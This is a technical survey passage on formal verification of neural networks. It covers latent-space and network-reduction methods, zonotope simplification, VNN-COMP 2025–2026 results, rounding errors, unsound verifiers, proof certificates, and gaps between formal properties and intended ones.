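A trained encoder can compress more than PCA when the data do not lie near a flat subspace. *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2025) uses such an encoder to verify control systems with many state variables. The encoder maps each state to a short code, and the set of codes is the latent space.

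Many states share one code, and their next states may have different codes. Suppose the state is (x₁, x₂) with x₂ in [−1, 1], the code is x₁, and the next value of x₁ is x₁ + x₂. From the code 0, the system can move to any code in [−1, 1]. A verifier that followed a single next code would miss most of these moves, so Reed and colleagues learn an enclosure of all possible next codes from data. They divide the latent space into cells and connect each cell to every cell that the enclosure reaches. They also enlarge the unsafe areas and shrink the goal to allow for errors in mapping them into the latent space.

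If every path from a cell reaches the goal safely, the system also reaches it safely from every original state whose code lies in that cell, with confidence 1 − δ, where δ = 10⁻⁵. The guarantee also depends on assumptions that sampling cannot confirm, including that the irregularity of the system's behaviour stays within a bound and that there is enough data to train an accurate model.

The largest example was a robot with a neural controller that steers by 24 distance readings. The encoder reduced these readings and the robot's position, 26 variables in total, to 2. The method verified about 48% of the latent space, which may differ from the share of the robot's states that it verified. Building the cells and their connections took about 104 minutes on average. In a related example with six variables, a coarse division of the original space took 51 minutes and verified only the states that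 were already in the goal.

In *PCA-DDReach*, Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2025) use principal components without dropping any. They train small ReLU networks to predict a simulated system's states from its starting state, compute star sets for these networks, and then enlarge the sets to allow for prediction errors. Because errors in different variables often rise and fall together, a box centred on the mean error with sides along the principal components can be much smaller than one with sides along the original axes.

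The size of this box comes from further simulations. In one experiment with a 12-variable quadcopter, Hashemi and colleagues ran 20,000 simulations and recorded the largest scaled error in each. For a guarantee of 99.99%, their rule uses the second-largest of these errors. A new run from the same distribution then stays within the enlarged set with a probability of at least 99.99%. For a 27-variable model of a car's powertrain, they guaranteed 95%, even if the real distribution differed from the simulated one by up to 4% in total variation, a standard measure of the distance between distributions. Such a result bounds how often a run leaves the set, but it does not prove that every starting state is safe, as the covering condition would.

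### A smaller network with an error bound

A verifier can analyse a smaller network f̂ in place of f and still prove a property of f if it knows how far apart their outputs can be. Let

ρ = the largest value of ‖f(x) − f̂(x)‖ over all x in X.

Every output of f then lies within ρ of the output that f̂ gives for the same input, so

f(X) ⊆ f̂(X) ⊕ B(ρ).

Here B(ρ) is the ball of radius ρ around zero, and ⊕ adds every point of one set to every point of the other. The guarantee still holds if ρ is replaced by an upper bound or f̂(X) by an outer approximation.

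The network in the running example can be replaced by ŷ = x₁ + 1/2, which has no ReLU neurons. The table of four cases shows that y always lies between x₁ and x₁ + 1 on the box, so y differs from ŷ by at most ρ = 1/2. The replacement's outputs range over [−0.5, 1.5]. Enlarging this interval by 0.5 on each side gives [−1, 2], which proves y ≤ 2.5.

In *Safety Verification of Neural Network Control Systems*, Xiang and Shao (2023) compute ρ by joining the two networks into one. Both receive the same input and run side by side, and a final layer subtracts one output from the other. If the smaller network has fewer layers, extra layers pass its values on unchanged. Any method that bounds a network's outputs can then bound the difference. The joint network is larger than the original, so this saves time only if the verifier uses the result repeatedly.

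Xiang and Shao replaced the controller in a cruise-control loop, which had five layers of 20 neurons, with a smaller one that had two layers of 5, and obtained ρ = 1.0234. They then computed the possible movements of two cars over 300 control steps after the car in front brakes, which took 1.1 seconds with the smaller controller and 12.4 seconds with the original. The bound on ρ holds only for the set of inputs they computed it for, so the controller's inputs must stay within that set at every step.

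The paper's inclusion formula and algorithm use a ball of radius ρ/2, but its definition of ρ requires the full radius. In the running example, half the radius would give [−0.75, 1.75] and exclude the true output 2. The published sets for the cruise controller are therefore not guaranteed to contain all its behaviour. Correcting the radius would enlarge the sets but need not add much computation.

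### Removing and merging neurons

A verifier can also shrink a network one layer at a time and account for the error at each step. Suppose neuron j in layer k has a post-activation aⱼ in [lⱼ, uⱼ]. Its contribution to neuron i in the next layer is Wᵢⱼaⱼ, which lies in Wᵢⱼ[lⱼ, uⱼ]. The verifier can delete neuron j and add this interval to the constant of neuron i. For each input, the smaller network then returns a set of outputs that contains the original network's output. If the property holds for all these sets, it holds for the original network.

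The total width that this adds to the next layer is

(uⱼ − lⱼ) · Σᵢ |Wᵢⱼ|.

Zhang and Xu delete every neuron for which this number is below a chosen threshold. A neuron that is off throughout the region has lⱼ = uⱼ = 0, so removing it causes no error.

In the running network, removing the second neuron on the whole box would add the interval [0, 2] to the output and give the box's range, [0, 4]. On the strip where x₂ ≥ 0.8, the second pre-activation is at most 0.2, so removing the neuron adds only [0, 0.2]. The resulting output range, [0, 2.2], proves the property there.

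Zhang and Xu first bound all neurons with CROWN. They then use only the neurons that remain to build a hybrid zonotope, which takes far more computation per neuron. The table shows how many neurons remained in a CIFAR-10 network for two sizes of pixel change.

| Layer | Original | Change of 0.001 | Change of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,768 | 2,613 | 2,752 |
| 2 | 8,192 | 251 | 513 |
| 3 | 16,384 | 115 | 114 |
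| 4 | 4,096 | 176 | 113 |
| 5 | 512 | 56 | 51 |
| 6 | 512 | 84 | 269 |

Overall, about 5% of the neurons remained for the smaller change and 6% for the larger one. The paper describes this as a 90% reduction in each layer, but more than half of the last layer remained for the larger change. Reducing the network and computing the output set took 3.2 seconds on average. These figures do not indicate how many images the method could verify.

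Zhang and Xu compared the method with α-CROWN on two MNIST networks, using 1,000 images in which bright pixels could become dark. With the smallest changes, both methods proved the same share of images robust. With the largest, the new method proved 69.2% robust on the smaller network, compared with 67.9% for α-CROWN, and 68.8% on the larger network, compared with 66.7%. It took about three times as long as α-CROWN in the first case and over five times as long in the second.

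*Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* (2023) gives a rule for deleting neurons by merging those with similar values. The rule replaces all neurons whose values stay close to some number v with a single neuron that always outputs v, and adds the resulting error to the next layer. The merged neurons might be ReLU neurons that stay near 0 or sigmoid neurons that stay near 1.

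*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) shows that a proof for a more heavily merged network also holds for a less heavily merged one. A verifier can therefore start with a very small network and restore neurons only if the proof fails. A violation found in the more heavily merged network may not occur in the less heavily merged one, because the added intervals may have caused it.

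Merging also preserves proofs about explanations. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) calls a set of input features a sufficient explanation if fixing those features keeps the predicted class the same, however the other features vary within a given radius. A set that is sufficient for the merged network is also sufficient for the original. The intervals that justify a merge hold for only one input region, so a new region requires new intervals.

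### Replacing zonotope generators with a box

Each unstable neuron adds a generator to a zonotope, so a deep network can end up with thousands of generators in a layer of only a few neurons. A verifier can replace some of them with a box. Let g₁, …, gₘ be the generators to remove in a layer with n neurons, and let

rᵢ = |g₁ᵢ| + |g₂ᵢ| + … + |gₘᵢ|,

where gⱼᵢ is the i-th entry of gⱼ. Since each variable eⱼ lies in [−1, 1], the sum g₁e₁ + … + gₘeₘ never exceeds rᵢ in absolute value in coordinate i. The verifier can therefore replace the m generators with n new ones, one along each axis, with lengths r₁, …, rₙ. This saves m − n generators. The new zonotope contains the old one, so the covering condition still holds and the proof still applies to the original network. Only precision can suffer.

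How much it suffers depends on the choice of generators. After the ReLU layer of the running network, the zonotope has the centre (1/2, 1/2) and four generators:

| Variable | Generator | Contribution to y = a₁ + a₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | (1/2, 1/2) | 1 |
| x₂ | (1/2, −1/2) | 0 |
| e₁ | (1/2, 0) | 1/2 |
| e₂ | (0, 1/2) | 1/2 |

Together they give y in [−1, 3]. If the verifier keeps x₁ and boxes the other three, the box has r₁ = r₂ = 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, and y ranges over 1 ± (1 + 1 + 1), or [−2, 4]. The range grows because the two entries of the x₂ generator, which cancelled in y before, vary independently in the box. If the verifier keeps x₂ and boxes the others instead, r₁ and r₂ are again 1, but y stays in [−1, 3].

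A common rule subtracts each generator's largest absolute entry from the sum of its absolute entries, then boxes the generators with the smallest differences. The difference is 0 for e₁ and e₂, which already lie along the axes. It is 1/2 for both x₁ and x₂, so the rule ranks them equally, regardless of which one matters to the next layer.

Boxing x₁ removes it from the formula for y, so the verifier can no longer deduce from y ≥ 2.5 that x₁ ≥ 0.5. A verifier that alternates forward and backward passes therefore has good reason to keep the generators of the input variables, even when boxing them would leave the forward bounds unchanged.

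### Starting from a hidden layer

The first layers of an image network are often the largest. In their conditional proof for the Audi driving network, Cheng and colleagues skipped these layers by starting from a monitored region of hidden activations, which they built from images of one stretch of the German A9 motorway. They report that allowing every possible pixel value always led to counterexamples that experts rejected as unlike real camera images, including some without texture.

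When the monitor raises a warning, the proof does not apply to the current image, so the vehicle still needs another safe way to respond.

The shape of the starting region determines whether the proof succeeds and how often the monitor raises a warning. Suppose the recorded inputs of the running network are (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 0), with hidden activations (2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 0). The smallest box around these activations is [0, 2] × [0, 2], which allows y = 4. Also recording the range of a₁ − a₂, as Cheng and colleagues did for neighbouring neurons, gives [−2, 2], which excludes no part of the box. Recording the range of a₁ + a₂ gives [0, 2], which proves the property. The region is then exactly the image of the input box, so no input in the box triggers a warning.

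The small network that recognises the input condition, such as a right-hand bend, adds a second source of error, because the proof covers only the images for which this network reports a bend. Cheng and colleagues let γ be the probability that an image shows a bend but the network fails to report it, and they state the guarantee with probability 1 − γ. When the condition is rare, this probability can be high even if the network misses a large share of the bends. If 5% of images show a right-hand bend and the network misses one bend in five, γ is 1%. The guarantee then holds with probability 99%, although the proof leaves out 20% of the bends.

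Some conditions were almost impossible to recognise from the late layers. For traffic in adjacent lanes, the trained classifier did little better than chance. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the driving network discarding information that is not needed to compute its output. Verifying a property that depends on such information would have to start in an earlier layer, where the information may still be present but there is more of the network to verify.

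## What current verifiers decide, and how a verdict can be wrong

Most of the measurements so far come from papers that introduce a new method. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held every year since 2020, gives a fairer comparison because its organisers run competing tools on shared problems. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the results of the July 2026 competition, in which 11 teams entered 13 tools. Several of the organisers also develop competing tools, but they run every entry on rented hardware of equal cost and publish the results.

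### How the competition scores a verdict

Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample and nothing for a timeout, and it loses 150 points for a wrong answer. On each benchmark, a set of related problems, the tool with the most points scores 100. The others score in proportion to their points, or 0 if their total is negative.

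The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it. They have no similar check for proofs, so they accept a proof unless another tool finds a valid counterexample to the same problem.

### Results in 2025 and 2026

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2025 competition had 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. Eight teams entered and one withdrew. α,β-CROWN won the regular track with 1,566.9 of 1,600 points. In 2026 it won again, with 2,344 of 2,400 points on 24 regular benchmarks. It solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems (94%), 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample.

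The leading tools use the methods described above. α,β-CROWN tunes linear bounds and splits cases. PyRAT, in third place, and CORA, in sixth, propagate zonotopes, while NNV, in fifth, uses star sets. NeuralSAT, in fourth, combines bounds with a technique from logic solvers that learns from failed combinations of neuron signs. Vibecheck, which came second with 3,108 problems solved, combines several of these methods. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

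The table compares three tools on seven of the 2026 benchmarks. A dash means the tool solved none of the problems or did not enter.

| Benchmark | Problems | Parameters | Time limit | α,β-CROWN | PyRAT | NNV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 13,000 | 116 s | 186 | 186 | 177 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 160 | 119 | 105 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 3.6 million | 100 s | 177 | 110 | 90 |
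| Certified training | 60 | not given | 360 s on average | 38 | 16 | 3 |
| Traffic signs | 45 | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 s | 36 | 1 | – |
| VGG16 | 18 | 138 million | 1,200 s on average | 18 | 15 | – |
| Vision transformers | 200 | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 123 | 70 | – |

Verifiers have improved greatly on the ACAS Xu problems. Some of these originally took days or did not finish, and three tools now solve all 186 within two minutes each. Verifiers are still weak on the traffic-sign networks, whose weights or activations take only the values −1 and 1. All the solved problems for these networks had counterexamples, so no tool proved that a property holds.

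SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, searches for counterexamples and then applies CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting problems into cases. It produced 544 proofs, while α,β-CROWN produced 1,982. The gap exists partly because the proposers of several image benchmarks removed problems that CROWN alone could prove.

### Networks in control loops

A separate event, ARCH-COMP, covers controllers that act repeatedly on a moving system. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes four tools and the same 12 benchmarks as in 2025. The event does not rank the tools. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, and JuliaReach uses zonotopes for the network. CROWN-Reach and immrax build on CROWN's linear bounds. JuliaReach and CROWN-Reach follow the physical motion with Taylor models, which are polynomials with a guaranteed error interval.

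The networks are small. The cruise controller has five layers of 20 neurons, and the controller for the Unicycle car model has one hidden layer of 500. A collision avoidance benchmark has nine networks, one for each previous advisory, each with five hidden layers of 20 neurons.

The properties cover a whole manoeuvre. In the cruise-control benchmark, the car in front starts 79 to 100 metres ahead and then brakes. The gap must stay above 10 metres plus the distance the following car covers in 1.4 seconds at its current speed, a total of about 52 metres at the start. The controller acts every 0.1 seconds for 5 seconds, so the verifier has to enclose 50 successive control actions and the cars' motion between them.

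immrax assumes that the controller reacts continuously, whereas the benchmarks hold each control action constant until the next decision. Its results therefore apply to a slightly different system.

### How these networks compare with deployed models

VGG16, with 138 million parameters, is the largest network in the 2026 competition. Each of its 18 properties requires the predicted class to stay the same when selected pixel values change slightly. The number of values that may change ranges from one to all 150,528. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties.

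The number of parameters in a network is, on its own, a poor guide to how hard the network is to verify. The image-generation benchmark includes networks with up to 68 million parameters, some of which contain a vision transformer, but only five inputs vary. One input sets the distance to a car in a generated picture, and the others control its surroundings. A second part of the network estimates the distance from the picture, and the property requires this estimate to stay close to the requested distance. α,β-CROWN proved 8 of the 21 properties and found counterexamples to 12.

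The benchmark of stand-alone vision transformers varies every pixel, so its networks have to be much smaller. They have two or three layers with three attention heads each, and simpler normalisation than ordinary transformers. They classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The property to verify is that the predicted class stays the same when every pixel value changes by at most 1/255, which is one brightness level.

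Deployed language models have billions of parameters, at least ten thousand times as many as these transformers. In the competition's text benchmark, safeNLP, the tools verify only a classifier with about 4,000 parameters, not the language model that turns each sentence into the list of 30 numbers the classifier reads. The TinyBERT study above also verified a small substitute.

Training for robustness makes larger image networks easier to verify but less accurate. On CIFAR-10, one network in the certified-training benchmark classifies 57.2% of images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved robustness to changes of 8/255 for 35.5%. For changes of 2/255, a wider network was more accurate than the standard one (85.4% against 83.5%), but α,β-CROWN proved robustness for fewer of its images (60.3% against 66.0%). The wider network may still be as robust, because α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 14.3% of its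 images, compared with 6.6% for the standard network, even with 1,000 seconds per image.

### Rounding can break a correct proof

The proofs in earlier sections treat weights and activations as real numbers. A computer stores numbers with limited precision and rounds the result of each operation, so the network that runs differs slightly from the one in the proof.

A contrived example uses the running network on the smaller box [−0.6, 0.6] × [−0.6, 0.6], where y never exceeds 1.2. Suppose the last layer also adds 16,777,216 (2²⁴) and subtracts it again. With real numbers this changes nothing, so a verifier can correctly prove that y ≤ 1.5. But single precision, a common 32-bit format, can represent only even whole numbers just above 2²⁴. At the input (0.6, 0.6), the hidden neurons output 1.2 and 0. If the computer adds the large constant first, it rounds the sum 16,777,217.2 to 16,777,218.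 Subtracting the constant then leaves y = 2, so the program violates the bound proved for real numbers.

If the computer instead cancels the two constants first, it gets 1.2. The order of addition can differ between processors and software libraries, so the same network file can give different outputs on two machines.

There is a standard limit on this error. When a computer adds n products in single precision, in any order, the result is off by at most about

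n · 2⁻²⁴ · (sum of the products' absolute values).

For the last layer with the large constants, this allows an error of about 8. Without them, it allows only about 0.00000014, so a property with a reasonable margin is safe.

A verifier also rounds when it computes its own bounds. Suppose it keeps three decimals and the exact upper bound is 2.5004. Rounding to the nearest value gives 2.500, which appears to prove y ≤ 2.5. Outward rounding rounds upper bounds up and lower bounds down, so it gives 2.501, and the verifier does not report a proof.

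Outward rounding makes the bounds valid for the real-number network. To cover the running program as well, each region must contain the rounded activations. If gₖ is layer k as the computer evaluates it, the covering condition becomes

gₖ(Rₖ₋₁) ⊆ Rₖ.

A verifier can satisfy this by widening each pre-activation interval by the error limit above and rounding outward. The limit holds for every order of addition, so the proof does too. The proof no longer applies if the network runs at a lower precision. PyRAT's developers say it is sound for floating-point numbers on ordinary processors, but they do not claim this for graphics processors, which the fastest verifiers rely on.

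### When a counterexample depends on the machine

In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. They therefore scored the competition twice, once requiring an exact violation and once allowing a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. The table shows how many wrong results each tool had under the two rules.

| Tool | Exact violation | Tolerance of 10⁻⁶ |
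|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |

The tolerance allows more counterexamples, and each of them can refute another tool's proof. SobolBox had by far the most errors because it reports that a property holds after sampling and optimising over inputs, without computing a region guaranteed to contain all the outputs. Its developer describes these verdicts as unsound.

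The exact rule also gave credit for contradictory verdicts. On the 200 CIFAR-100 problems, NNV received credit for 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN for 29 counterexamples, so at least 19 problems must have received both verdicts. NNV still lost no points and came first on that benchmark. With the tolerance, NNV had 19 errors across all benchmarks.

But a tolerance can make a true property count as false. The network in the running example satisfies y < 2.00005 because its maximum is 2. If a counterexample may miss the required output by 10⁻⁴, it needs only y ≥ 1.99995, and the input (1, 0) qualifies.

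In 2026, the organisers required each counterexample's input to lie exactly within the region and ran every counterexample in one fixed software environment. If the output violates the property only up to a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool still earns points, but its counterexample cannot refute another tool's proof. Near the boundary, two tools can therefore both earn points for contradictory answers.

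### Errors in the verifiers

A verifier can also contain programming errors. The 2026 report lists 1,135 results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Agate, an early prototype, accounts for 955 of them. A late bug corrupted the counterexamples Agate wrote out, so many of its "violated" verdicts may have been right. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum had 58 and α,β-CROWN had one. The report lists none for Vibecheck, PyRAT or NNV, but they may have made errors that nobody detected.

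Some benchmarks are designed to catch such errors. SAT ReLU encodes 100 logical formulas whose answers its proposer knows in advance. SoundnessBench contains counterexamples that its proposers hid from the usual gradient-based searches, so a false claim of proof can be caught even if the other tools miss the counterexample. NeuralSAT solved 27 of SoundnessBench's 60 problems but gave eight wrong results and finished with −930 points. α,β-CROWN solved 59, more than any other tool, but its one error put it behind Vibecheck, which solved 53.

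The proposers of the vision-transformer benchmark removed images with known counterexamples, so the benchmark may fail to expose unsound verifiers, as Ladner and colleagues note. A tool called ACT received credit for proofs on all 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN received credit for 123. On CIFAR-100, ACT proved only 35 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 127. ACT's transformer result may be correct, but without another way to check the 200 proofs, they are weak evidence that ACT is the best tool for transformers.

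### Certificates that a separate program can check

A proof certificate records enough of the verifier's proof for a much simpler program to check that proof without repeating the search, so users would not need to trust the verifier.

For the running network and the property y ≤ 2.5, a certificate can list the three cases from the earlier case split, with a multiplier for each input limit that the proof uses:

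| Case | Bound on y | Multipliers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First neuron off | (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 | ½ for x₁ ≤ 1, ½ for −x₂ ≤ 1 | y ≤ 2 |
| Both neurons on | 2x₁ | 2 for x₁ ≤ 1 | y ≤ 2 |
| First on, second off | x₁ + x₂ | 1 for x₁ ≤ 1, 1 for x₂ ≤ 1 | y ≤ 2 |

The checker confirms that the cases cover the whole box and that each bound follows from the network. It then multiplies and adds the inequalities with exact fractions, so rounding cannot affect the check. The verifier may have found the five multipliers by gradient ascent in single precision, or even by guessing, but the check fails if they are wrong.

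Certificates get longer as the number of branches grows, and some of the CIFAR-10 problems above took tens of thousands. A checked certificate proves the property only for the network computed in exact real arithmetic, unless the inequalities include the rounding errors of the running program. VNN-COMP does not yet require certificates, but its organisers name this as a longer-term goal.

### A correct proof of the wrong property

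Careful rounding and certificates don't help if the formal property differs from the one people care about. The file format can cause such a difference. The first version of VNN-LIB, the competition's language for properties, had no precise syntax, and each team wrote its own program to read it. The 2026 version has a formal grammar and can express more properties, including some that involve several networks.

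There is a larger gap between a pixel box and the images that a person would judge alike. Most people will not notice if every pixel of a photograph becomes two brightness levels lighter, but a robustness proof for a box that allows one level of change does not cover the lighter photograph. The proof also does not cover shifting the picture sideways by one pixel, which can change the values along a sharp edge from black to white.

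Replacing the intended set of inputs with a box can also make the property too strict. The MetaRoom benchmark concerns a camera that moves by, for example, a hundredth of a millimetre. Its box lets each pixel vary independently between the lowest and highest values that pixel takes during the movement. The box contains every view from the moving camera, so a property proved for the box also holds for those views. But a counterexample may combine pixel values that no camera position produces. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 properties and found counterexamples to six.

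Each input region in safeNLP is a box around the lists of numbers that represent one sentence and its automatically generated variations. The box may exclude some ways a person could phrase the sentence, and many points inside it may not correspond to any sentence. α,β-CROWN decided all 1,080 problems, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples, but the boxes match real sentences only loosely, so these counts don't measure how many real sentences the classifier gets wrong.

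The model of the system around the network can also be wrong. One stability benchmark replaces a quadrotor's equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to imitate the quadrotor. α,β-CROWN solved all 80 problems, but its proofs apply to this imitation and may not hold for the quadrotor itself.

Some benchmarks narrow the gap by placing a generator in front of the network. In one benchmark, the generator produces sheared versions of a handwritten digit from a few numbers, and the verifier varies those numbers instead of the pixels. Six tools solved all 72 of its problems. The proofs cover the distortions the generator can produce, which may differ from those in real handwriting.

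When engineers know the physics of a disturbance, they can describe the region more accurately. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2026) studies a network that reconstructs images from radio signals. An error in the receiver's estimate of the channel rotates all signal values by the same unknown angle. Separate intervals would let the values rotate independently, so the researchers added a layer that applies one shared rotation. With angles of up to 10 degrees, the whole method certified 192 cases as safe, while the same robust training with separate intervals certified 19.

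They also tested the decoder with two real radios. The largest average pixel error was 0.082, below the certified limit of 0.128. The certificate assumes that the receiver corrects the signal's strength perfectly and that the remaining noise stays within the chosen region. The result is consistent with these assumptions, but it cannot show that they hold for every transmission.
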